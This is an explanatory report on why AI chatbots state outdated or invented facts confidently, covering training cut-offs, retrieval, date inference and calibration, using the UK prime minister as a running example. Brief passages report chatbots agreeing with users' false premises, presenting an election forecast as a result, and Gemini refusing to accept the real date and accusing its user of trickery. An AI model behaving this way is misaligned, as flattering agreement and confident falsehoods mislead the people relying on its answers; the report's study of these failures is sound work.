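# Outdated and False Claims Stated with Confidence by AI Chatbots

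## What counts as a confident falsehood, and how a chatbot produces an answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek answer questions in ordinary language. They get many factual questions right, but they also make false statements and tend to word these as firmly as the correct ones. Asking a chatbot "Who is the UK prime minister?" in September 2026 is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

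The correct answer is Andy Burnham. He took office on 20 July 2026, when Keir Starmer stepped down two years after winning a general election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade* (2026). Britain can change its prime minister without an election, and Burnham is the seventh person to hold the office since 2016. Writing about British politics from those ten years therefore names seven different people as the current prime minister, each correct at the time.

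A chatbot can get it wrong in four ways:

- It outputs "Keir Starmer" because that was the right name in the text from which its developer built it. This is stale recall: an answer that was true when the developer collected the training data and has since become false.
- It outputs a name that was never right, say "Margaret Ellison". This is fabrication, which some researchers call confabulation.
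- It searches the web, finds an article from 2025 and repeats the name in it. This is a retrieval error.
- The user writes "Wes Streeting is prime minister now, isn't he?" and the chatbot agrees. This is sycophancy: agreeing with or pleasing the user beyond what the evidence warrants.

In each case the reader sees a name in a short, unhedged sentence. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek named Starmer on 15 September 2026. The reader cannot tell from the answer whether the name came from old training data or an old web page, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the fault.

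The remedy for stale recall is newer information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes one common method, in which developers give the model access to external databases of recent facts so they don't have to repeat the full training process. Teaching the model to be more cautious probably helps less, because text from 2025 overwhelmingly supports the answer "Starmer" and contains no hint that it will become outdated.

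Caution is much closer to the right remedy for fabrication. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes experiments in which a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced incorrect responses without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models. Newer data would help only where it contained the missing fact.

A chatbot that makes a retrieval error has already looked something up, so telling it to search more may only bring in more old pages. The developer has to improve how the system selects pages and checks their dates. A sycophantic chatbot might give the right answer to a user who asked neutrally, so more facts would not help much. In that case, the developer has to change how training treats agreement with the user.

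The remedies can also work against each other. Web search, added to correct outdated recall, can introduce retrieval errors. A chatbot that resists mistaken users may also resist a user who correctly points out that Burnham has replaced Starmer.

### The path of an answer

Every chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, called a token. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". A token may be a whole word or a fragment. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may process as D, EEP, SEE and K.

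The model is only one part of the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which adds a chat interface, content processing and web access. Two products built on the same model can therefore give different answers about who the prime minister is if one searches the web and the other does not.

The first stage is pre-training. The developer gathers text from across the internet, filters it, and has the model predict it piece by piece, over billions or trillions of examples. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns the link between "Prime Minister" and "Keir Starmer"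 from news articles in much the same way as it learns grammar.

A model's stored knowledge is what it can recall from its weights after training, without looking anything up. This knowledge is not kept in a table of office holders that an engineer could open and correct.

Stale recall arises at this stage, because politics keeps changing after the collection of training text ends. Developers usually publish an end date for the training data, called the stated cut-off. The effective cut-off is the date up to which the model can answer reliably on a given subject, and it may be earlier. For example, a model with a stated cut-off of June 2026 might be reliable on British ministers only to the end of 2025.

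Fabrication also begins here. Along with particular names, the model learns what a prime minister's name generally looks like and what kind of sentence it appears in. When the text it learned from contains little about the fact itself, the model can still use the general pattern.

Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much of an assistant. Given a question, it might continue with five more questions, as if completing a quiz sheet. Developers then make it useful through post-training. They train it to imitate example conversations, and they use people's ratings of its outputs to make the kinds of answers people prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can often replace the human ratings with an automatic check of the result.

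Ratings are one possible source of sycophancy. If raters tend to give higher marks to answers that agree with them, training will strengthen agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right. Post-training could in principle also remove much of the fabrication, since the developer can reward answers such as "I don't know". But if the examples and ratings favour plausible guesses, the model will continue to produce them. After post-training, the developer releases the model, and its weights stay fixed until the next update.

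Before the user's first message, the developer places a text called the system prompt in the model's input. It typically covers the assistant's name, its manner and the tools it may use, and it often gives today's date. A line giving the date as 15 September 2026 gives the model a reason to treat its stored knowledge of who is prime minister as possibly out of date, though the line doesn't include the current prime minister's name.

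The next step is deciding whether to search. Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, and placing them in the model's input before it answers. In some products the user switches search on; in others the model produces a search request when the question seems to need one. This step is the main opportunity to catch stale recall. If the training data end before July 2026 and no search takes place, the weights contain nothing that identifies Burnham as the new prime minister. But the running question looks easy to answer without a search. It has no obvious sign that current information is needed, as a question about last night's football would, and stored knowledge would have answered it correctly for most of any prime minister's term.

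If the chatbot does search, software copies passages from the pages it found into the input, next to the user's question. This step can introduce retrieval errors. A passage copied from a 2025 page may well refer to "the prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer" in the present tense without giving a date. Similarly, in a BBC test covered by the technology news site DIGIT, Microsoft's Copilot referred to out-of-date articles for news about Scottish independence. A recent page can also mislead if its author was wrong or joking.

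Last, the model generates the answer. It computes probabilities for the next token from the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved passages. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. This basic loop does not check whether the finished sentence is true.

Some newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, where they can note the date and request a search. This reasoning can still be wrong, because the model generates it by the same token-by-token process as the answer.

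A fabricated name appears during generation. Once the text reads "The current prime minister is", almost every likely continuation is a name, and an admission of ignorance is awkward to fit in. If the user has already mistakenly given the name as "Wes Streeting", that name can become a more likely continuation, and post-training may have added a general tendency to agree.

### Falsehood, lying and confidence

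A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In this report, the term covers stale recall and fabrication, the two failures that originate in the model's weights. Retrieval errors and sycophancy have separate names because the false claim comes from outside the model, either from a web page or from the user's message.

Other writers use different definitions. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative, which is output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Under the alternative definition, "Keir Starmer" would not be a hallucination, because the training data fully support it. Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity that published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, gives separate marks for factuality, which includes avoiding hallucination, and timeliness, which covers outdated information. A hallucination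 rate from one study may therefore leave out errors that another study counts.

None of these definitions requires a lie. Lying is usually understood as asserting what one believes to be false, with intent to deceive. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, but even if they do, stale recall would not be lying, since all of the model's stored knowledge may support the answer "Starmer". Sycophancy comes closest to lying, because the model may give the right name when asked a neutral question and the wrong one when asked a leading question. Training on human ratings could explain that pattern without any aim to deceive, though.

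Identifying sycophancy also requires a comparison with a neutral question. In a test described by TechRound, the consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots about ISAs, British tax-free savings accounts, and deliberately gave the annual allowance as £25,000 when it was £20,000. The question thus contained a false premise, a false assumption built into its wording. ChatGPT and Copilot gave confident guidance without correcting the error. Their answers to this leading question alone don't show whether they were sycophantic, because they may have been able to give the right allowance when asked directly, or they may have lacked the figure altogether.

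"Confidence" can refer to the wording of an answer or to the probability that the model assigns to it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Each answer was a plain date with no sign of doubt, but the model probably assigned each a low probability, since a model that put most of its probability on one date would be unlikely to give three different ones.

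An outdated answer can look identical to a guess, even though the model produces it quite differently. A model might give "Starmer" a probability of 95 per cent (an illustrative figure) and repeat the name every time. Asking the same question again therefore exposes guesses fairly well but outdated answers poorly.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is measured over many answers, so a well-calibrated model can still be wrong about who the prime minister is, just as a day with a 70 per cent chance of rain can stay dry.

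Abstention means declining to answer, or responding "I don't know". Evaluators can treat it as a third category, separate from right and wrong answers, and OpenAI argues that an error is worse than an abstention. People who evaluate large numbers of chatbot answers often sort them with a grader model, a language model that marks another model's answers. This saves a great deal of labour, but the grader can also make mistakes.

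A chatbot can also qualify its answer instead of stating it flatly or declining to give one. In September 2026, a chatbot with no web access and training data from early 2026 cannot know about Burnham, but it could still truthfully say that Keir Starmer was prime minister at the time of its latest information and that this may have changed.

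## Why a model's knowledge stops at a date and thins out before it

If a developer stops collecting text on 30 April 2026, more training on that text will not teach the model that Andy Burnham is prime minister. The text covers the months just before that date, but only thinly.

### How repetition builds a fact

Training on a single sentence such as "Prime Minister Keir Starmer said on Tuesday" changes a model's weights very little, and many of the millions of other sentences push the same weights in other directions. The model reliably links Starmer to the office only after his name has appeared with the title many times, in news reports, encyclopedia entries, transcripts and forum arguments.

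Pre-training favours people who have held an office for a long time. Suppose the web produces the same number of sentences naming the current prime minister every month, and a developer collects everything written between July 2024 and 20 September 2026. The collection would contain 24 months of sentences naming Starmer and two months naming Burnham, so Burnham's share would be 2/26, or about 8 per cent. Pre-training pushes a model towards matching such proportions, so with no other clue it would give Burnham a probability of roughly 8 per cent, even though the correct answer is in its training data. A date earlier in the text might change that probability if the model has learned to use it.

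The imbalance shrinks over time because people go on writing about an event for years. Burnham's arrival in Downing Street will appear in biographies, election histories and passing remarks about the 2020s, so a collection made in 2028 will hold far more text about July 2026 than one made in September 2026. The last few months before any collection date are thin because people are still writing about them.

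Meanwhile the old pages about Starmer stay online, and nobody will go back and change them.

### Stated and effective cut-offs

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distinction between stated and effective cut-offs, and estimated the effective one separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia. It gives the hypothetical example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cut-off of 2023, without realising that the model's version of the tax code dates from 2022.

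The method relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token based on the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 10 if the model gave every correct token a probability of one in ten, and 2 if each probability were one in two. Text that closely resembles the training data tends to score low.

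Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and saved one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the most extreme scores and averaged the rest by month. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better, so a model trained mostly on the 2019 text of the article on Liverpool should score lower on the 2019 wording than on the 2022 wording. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia.

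The results for some models matched their documentation. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were all trained on the Pile, a public dataset that contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity dropped noticeably around that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia text from the middle of 2019, almost four years earlier. Model size did not explain such differences, since both small and large Pythia and LLaMA models had their lowest perplexity at the expected date.

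To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of open training data for copies of the articles and matched each copy to its closest monthly version. They found two problems.

Most of these models rely heavily on Common Crawl, an archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web. A snapshot from 2023 contains many copies of Wikipedia text going back as far as 2016, because other sites copied the articles and never updated them. In RedPajama, more than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents came from versions older than 2023. Adding newer snapshots therefore brings in old text along with the new.

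The second problem is with de-duplication, the step in which developers remove repeated text. The filters missed near-copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, and sometimes missed exact copies. The up-to-date copy of Wikipedia typically appeared once, while older versions could appear several times. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but its articles still got in through other sites, and the model best matched versions from around January 2020.

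The closest thing to an experiment on repetition is a comparison of two versions of Pythia. The developers trained one on the Pile, which deliberately includes its March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and the other on a de-duplicated Pile. In the second version, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cut-off moved earlier. The extra copies had evidently kept the cut-off at March 2020 despite the older pages.

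I would not treat these results as an error rate. Most of a Wikipedia article's wording stays the same from month to month, so a model could match the 2019 text best and still have learned a fact from 2022. When the researchers also ran the method on New York Times articles, the effective cut-offs agreed with the stated ones. News archives grow as new articles are added, whereas a Wikipedia page exists in dozens of successive versions, so the mismatch may be worst for pages that people keep revising, such as a page on who holds an office.

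### Testing the boundary with dated questions

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models with questions instead. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 after checking by hand. Nobody could have answered these questions reliably before the news broke. One example is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. They rejected questions with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

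Every model received the same instruction to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" where appropriate. A grader model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The researchers then ordered the scores by event date and ran a changepoint algorithm, which divides the sequence into stretches, each with its own average. The algorithm adds a break only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. A sharp fall in the average marks a probable end of training data, and a model can have more than one.

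| Model | Stated cut-off | Breaks found | Average score before first break (0–2) | Refusals after last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | 1.46 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
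| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 0.36 | 13% |

Grok-4 and GPT-4o behaved much as their developers' dates suggested. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights, declined ten months before its stated cut-off. Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024, so a user relying on the January 2025 date would have overestimated how well it covered the previous two years.

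Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double breaks may reflect separate phases of training. I have some doubts about that explanation for the February 2023 break. A dozen of the 35 models they list, from nine developers, show their first break in that month, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same time. A change around that date in the questions, or in the web text that all the developers use, seems at least as plausible.

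The last column may matter most for confident falsehoods. GPT-4o declined nearly every question about events after its break. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, declined only 13 per cent and scored an average of 0.14 out of 2, so it answered most of the questions and got very few right. Small models may be riskier in this respect in general, but the pattern is uneven, since Llama 3.1 8B, also small, declined 81 per cent.

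Asking a model for its cut-off date is a poor substitute for testing for it. Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

The benchmark has known sources of error. A model can correctly guess the winner of a tennis semi-final half the time, and the grader may accept a plausible but outdated answer, such as that George Foreman is still alive. These errors add noise but don't move the estimated boundary much. One model got full marks on only 20 of 252 questions about events after its boundary, and the algorithm still placed the boundary correctly.

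Refusals are harder to interpret, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after a certain date whether or not its weights contain an answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting, which fitted its stated cut-off of October 2023. When the researchers added a line to the system prompt giving its cut-off as November 2023 and repeated the question, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November 2023 in San Francisco.

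The case shows that one line in the prompt can turn a denial into a specific answer, so the denial was weak evidence about what the weights contained. The weights seem to have contained the fact all along, and post-training seems to have taught the model to stop at October, but Paleka and colleagues are careful not to claim this. News reports were already discussing a November visit in October 2023, so the model could have guessed the date.

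Developers mean different things by a cut-off. The date may apply only to the pre-training text, while material collected later for post-training adds a little newer information. A model can't have been trained on anything published after its release unless the developer later changes the weights.

### What current models could have learned about Burnham

The newest models have fairly recent training data by past standards. GPT-4o's August 2024 version came out ten months after its stated cut-off. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that such gaps were shrinking, and the dates on developers' pages suggest that they have continued to shrink.

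Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of the model's training data and 9 June 2026 as its release date, a gap of a little over four months. For its successor, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 and 1 September 2026, a gap of two months counting from the end of June. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cut-off for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic (2026) dates the release of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to September and that of Haiku 5.5 to October, so their gaps range from about two months to about four. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cut-off of 30 April 2026.

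All these dates fall before 20 July 2026, when Burnham took office, so text collected by the models' stated cut-offs cannot report that he did. Some models' text could cover more of the lead-up than others'. Xinhua's *Andy Burnham officially becomes British prime minister* (2026) reports that Labour's heavy losses in the May local elections led to growing calls for Starmer to go, and that on 22 June he announced he would resign once the party had chosen a successor. GPT-6 Astra's stated cut-off comes before all of these events. Text gathered to the end of June would include about a week of reports that Starmer was leaving, and perhaps some speculation about Burnham, who had returned to Parliament on 19 June.

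A week of coverage is very little compared with two years of text that describes Starmer as prime minister. If the findings in *Dated Data* apply to current models, Claude Fable 5.1's weights probably favour the older information. The findings may not fully apply, because Anthropic says it de-duplicates and filters its training data, and methods may have improved since 2024. But Anthropic also trains on synthetic text produced by other models, and text from an older model may well contain that model's outdated facts.

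Anthropic makes its own distinction between stated and effective dates, listing a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" that can be months apart. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned from data up to July 2025, but the comparison table on the Fable 5.1 page lists Haiku 4.5's knowledge cutoff as February 2025. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. I would want an independent test before treating June as reliable, because any collection of training data covers its final weeks thinly. LLMLagBench's published results don't include such a test, since they cover only models released up to 2025.

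### How fast a stored name goes out of date

A model's knowledge is already out of date when it is released, and it becomes more so as people go on using the model long afterwards. This matters more for facts that change often.

The UK changed prime minister six times from July 2016 to July 2026, or about 0.6 times a year. As an illustration, if changes came at random at that constant rate, the chance of one in any given month would be about 0.6/12, or 5 per cent. A model's stored name would then still be right after one month with probability 0.95, and after twelve months with probability 0.95¹², about 54 per cent. Replacing months with ever shorter steps gives the exact probability that the name is still right after g years without new information, which is exp(−0.6g).

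| Time since the training data ended | Chance that the stored name is still right |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% |
| 6 months | 74% |
| 1 year | 55% |
| 2 years | 30% |

Anthropic says it will not retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027. By then its training data will be 14 months old. At this rate of change, the formula gives about a 50 per cent chance that a product still using the model without web search would name the wrong prime minister.

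The rate is debatable because the ten-year window begins and ends with a change of prime minister, which raises the count. Leaving out the first change gives 0.5 changes a year and a 61 per cent chance that a stored answer is still right after one year. Changes also don't come at a constant rate. Britain had two within two months in the autumn of 2022, and a prime minister who has just announced a resignation is more likely to go than one who has just won a landslide. The formula gives GPT-6 Astra's stored answer an 80 per cent chance of still being right on 15 September 2026, 138 days after its cut-off, but by then the answer had been wrong for eight weeks.

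The answer to "Who was the UK prime minister on 1 May 2025?" will always be Keir Starmer. The rate of change is zero, so the probability that the answer is still correct stays at 100 per cent however old the training data are. A model may answer both this question and the previous one from the same learned link between the office and the name. That link doesn't indicate when it might stop being true, so the model has to infer whether the answer could have changed from the wording of the question and any information it has about today's date.

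### Putting newer facts into the weights

Developers have three ways to change what a model has stored: train a new model, continue training the old one, or edit individual facts.

Training a new model from a fresh collection is the most thorough approach because it updates everything together, from Burnham's new job to the names of his ministers, but it is slow and expensive. Cheng and colleagues note that someone edits Wikipedia about every two seconds, and no training schedule can keep up with that. Each new crawl also includes old pages, so the new model still trains on them. The Pile suggests a partial remedy, repeating recent reference pages so that they carry more weight. This seems sensible for lists of office holders, but the developer has to know in advance which pages matter, and it doesn't cover changes after collection ends.

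Continued training starts from the existing weights and feeds in newer text. It costs less than starting again, but the new text can damage what the model learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Pęzik and colleagues give this as one reason major updates to models are rare. The model uses the same weights for many facts, so an adjustment that improves predictions about July 2026 can worsen predictions about something unrelated. Developers can mix older text back in to limit the damage, but this adds to the cost.

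Continued training may also change how a model behaves when it doesn't know. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2 with a Polish model that other developers had built from it by continued pre-training. The original refused nearly all questions about events in 2025 and got all 15 it attempted wrong. The derived model attempted at least 47 of the 252 questions beyond its own boundary, since it earned at least partial credit on that many, but it scored zero on the other 81 per cent. This is a single pair of models, and their post-training differed too, so the continued pre-training may not be the cause. A developer who updates a model this way should probably check that it can still say "I don't know".

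Editing is the narrowest of the three. The developer calculates a small change to selected weights so that a prompt such as "The UK prime minister is" produces "Andy Burnham". In principle this takes far less computation than training on a large body of text, and it suits a case where one known fact has changed.

One event can change many facts. Burnham became Labour leader on 17 July and replaced Starmer as prime minister three days later. "Who leads the Labour Party?" and "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?" now have different answers, while "Who won the 2024 general election for Labour?" does not. A successful edit to the model has to change the first two answers and leave the third alone. It also has to stop the model from describing Starmer as the current prime minister when someone asks about him by name, which may draw on different weights. Checking only the sentence that the developer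 edited would miss failures on these other questions, so a proper test needs both related and unrelated questions.

For a single well-known change, developers can add the new fact to the system prompt without changing the model's weights. Anthropic reportedly did this after the American election of 2024. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked system prompt for its Claude chatbot, then running a model with a November 2024 cut-off, that included the fact that Donald Trump was the current president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. A similar sentence about Burnham would correct the answer to the running question in a day. But somebody at the company would have to notice each change and write the sentence, and nobody is going to do that for every mayor, chief executive and football manager.

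## How a model works out today's date

A chatbot that names Keir Starmer as prime minister can warn that its answer may be out of date only if it has some idea how much time has passed since its training data ended. At the rate of change used earlier, a prime minister's name learned in training has about a 50 per cent chance of still being right after 14 months. A model that assumes its training data ended yesterday would put the chance near 100 per cent and have no reason to give a warning.

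A language model has no clock. It can infer a date from patterns in its training text, or read one in the system prompt if the developer put it there.

The training text suggests a date that is too early by the time anyone uses the model. If people used Claude Fable 5.1 evenly from its release until the earliest date Anthropic might retire it, the average conversation would take place around 1 March 2027, eight months after the model's training data ended. Without a date in its prompt, the model would therefore do best to guess a date well after its cut-off.

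### The year implied by grammar

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of what a model treats as the present. The associative test never mentions the current year. The researchers, who work at Stanford University, gave models the opening "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities for the next word. "Was" or "were" implies that 1960 is in the past, while "is", "are" or "will" implies that it is the present or the future. They repeated this for every year in a range. The associative year is the first year y for which

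p(was, were | "In y there") < p(is, are, will | "In y there").

These five verbs took up more than 90 per cent of the probability on average, so other continuations hardly affect the result.

Across 13 base models, the associative year missed the end of the pre-training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method from *Dated Data*. The associative year was exactly right for four models, a year or two early for eight and a year late for one. RedPajama, which best matched Wikipedia text from 2019, switched tense at 2021, although its data ran to June 2023. Adding a month to the prompt cut the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but placed OLMo2-7B in January 2029, five years too late.

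The associative year seems to come from simple counts in the training text. The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo2 models on one collection of text and then another. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of both. The counts alone implied 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. Between the two training stages, the smaller OLMo2 model's associative year moved from 2021 to 2023, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024.

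The researchers also found where the larger model holds this information. They ran it on one year, replaced a single component of its internal activity with the value from a run on another year, and checked whether the verb changed to match. The verb did change, across a wide band of layers. Replacing a randomly chosen component had no systematic effect.

### The year a model gives when asked

The declarative test asks for the year, using ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models do badly on it. The ten answers from the smaller OLMo2 model averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Supervised fine-tuning is the first step of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. After this step, the model answered 2023 to all ten prompts, and the average probability it assigned to its chosen year rose from about 6 per cent to 60 per cent.

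The most common year in those example conversations was also 2023. The researchers tested whether this was the cause by adding 200 to the years in the conversations and retraining the model, which then gave the year as 2223. When they instead removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 every time. This suggests that learning to follow instructions makes the answer consistent, while the years in the examples determine which year the model gives.

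A developer who reuses old example conversations might therefore teach a new model an old date. The study didn't test this directly, but it could explain a September 2025 case that van Adrichem and colleagues cite. The software developer Simon Willison asked Nano Banana, a Google model with a documented cut-off of June 2025, about events in December 2024, and its answer placed that date in the future.

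### What changes when the prompt gives a year

Developers usually deal with the problem by stating the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with the sentence "The current year is", followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They used a smaller OLMo2 model that they had fine-tuned with a similar sentence. The year the model gave when asked matched the prompt in 94.6 per cent of cases, but the associative year matched in only 1.7 per cent. When told that the year was 1988, the model answered 1988 but still used the past tense for years up to 2021.

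Larger and newer models did not solve the problem, as these shares of the 351 target years show:

| Model | Declared year matched the prompt | Associative year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 1.7 per cent figure, or six target years out of 351, probably makes the problem look worse than it is for a chatbot. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt stated, so all six matches must fall within those twelve years, where the prompt worked about half the time. A chatbot normally needs to move its assumed date forward by only a year or two, so failures on distant years such as 1988 and 2223 matter little. Half is still a poor success rate, given that the model correctly repeats the stated year when asked.

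Changing the weights didn't reliably make the two years match either. Fine-tuning on conversations with shifted years moved the declared year to within a year of every target, but the associative year matched the target in only one of eight models. When the researchers edited the weights directly, an edit aimed at the declared year left the associative year in the early 2020s, and an edit aimed at verb tense left the declared year at 2022 or 2023. A developer who tests an update only by asking the model for the year would miss a remaining error in the associative year.

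It is less clear how much this matters to users. The models were small and openly available, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned and edited the weights of a version with only one billion. They measured verb tense and did not test whether the mismatch causes wrong answers in a commercial product. A chatbot might correctly give the date as 15 September 2026 and still write "Keir Starmer is the prime minister", because the verb and the name come from the same old text. This mechanism seems plausible to me, but the study provides no direct evidence for it.

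### Eighteen facts and no single year

In an appendix, van Adrichem and colleagues tried to work out the date from what a model recalls. If a model names PyeongChang as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics, that suggests a date between 2018 and 2021. They chose 18 recurring facts of this kind, including the UK prime minister, the US president, the Oscar for best picture and the animal of the Chinese zodiac. They phrased each in three ways and tested both OLMo2 models before and after fine-tuning.

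The answers did not point to any single year. The researchers counted an answer as current if it was right around the 2023 cut-off. Before fine-tuning, the models never declined to answer. Only 4 per cent of their answers were current, 81 per cent were real but older, and 15 per cent named someone or something that had never held the title. After fine-tuning, the models declined 54 per cent of the prompts and gave invented answers to 5 per cent, and the share of current answers rose to 25 per cent.

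The older answers are out of date even relative to the models' own training data. The same base models switched tense at 2023 and 2024, so their grammar was current while most of their facts were not. A likely reason is that older facts are repeated more often in the training text, which also makes the effective cut-off earlier. A model therefore can't safely judge how recent its knowledge is from the facts it recalls. Even if a developer gave it the exact date on which training data collection ended, its answer about an office holder might still come from several years earlier.

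### The result of an election that had not happened

In early June 2024, a month before the British general election, journalists at Sky News asked ChatGPT who had won it. According to the Croatian news site tportal, ChatGPT answered that the election, held on 4 July, had been a significant victory for Labour. The journalists asked several times in different ways and got the same answer. According to a later report reposted by Newsio, ChatGPT said Labour had won 467 seats, the Conservatives 101 and the Liberal Democrats 46.

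The answer cited Wikipedia and a New Statesman article about who was going to win, so ChatGPT had evidently presented a forecast as a result. Labour did win on 4 July, so the main claim was false in June and true a month later, almost the reverse of stale recall. Inside Telecom's *OpenAI's AI Now Dabbles in Politics* reports that ChatGPT also named Joe Biden as the winner of the 2024 American presidential election, months before Donald Trump won it.

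Newsio's *ChatGPT tells users Labour has already won the election* (2024) carries a statement to Sky News in which OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois blamed the wording of the questions. She said ChatGPT sometimes responded as if an event had occurred when a user asked about it in the past tense. For example, asking "Who won the election?" before anyone has voted falsely implies that the election has already taken place.

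The Stanford study offers some support for this explanation. In a separate test, the researchers named events without giving their dates, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to the 2028 Games. The OLMo2 models favoured the past tense even for events still to come. Apparently the name of an event was not enough for them to place it in the future, so they would be unlikely to correct a question that put it in the past tense. The comparison is only suggestive, because ChatGPT was a different and much larger system with web pages in its input. Its answer included the date of the election, and comparing that date with the current one would have exposed the mistake.

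Other chatbots handled the question better, but not perfectly. Llama 2, a model from Meta, answered that the election had not yet taken place, but added that nobody had announced the date, which was no longer true. An app called Ask AI declined to answer, citing a data cutoff of September 2021. OpenAI soon changed ChatGPT's answer to say that the election was due on 4 July. Tech.co's *ChatGPT Shirks Election Questions After Inaccurate Answers* reports that ChatGPT avoided election questions afterwards, which prevents this error but doesn't make the model better at working out the date.

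### Denying events that have happened

A model can also make the opposite mistake and reject true news because it seems to come from the future. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pre-training data went only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, it rejected this and, in his words, kept "inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Once it could search the web, it found the correct date and apologised.

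Users have reported similar errors during ordinary work, when nobody was arguing about the date. In April 2025, a user of Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. The model's intermediate reasoning had described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to a fault in the user's system clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised, then wrote that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when its writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a non-fiction newsletter, the summary of the model's reasoning treated the text as a "purely fictional scenario" because it was set in 2025.

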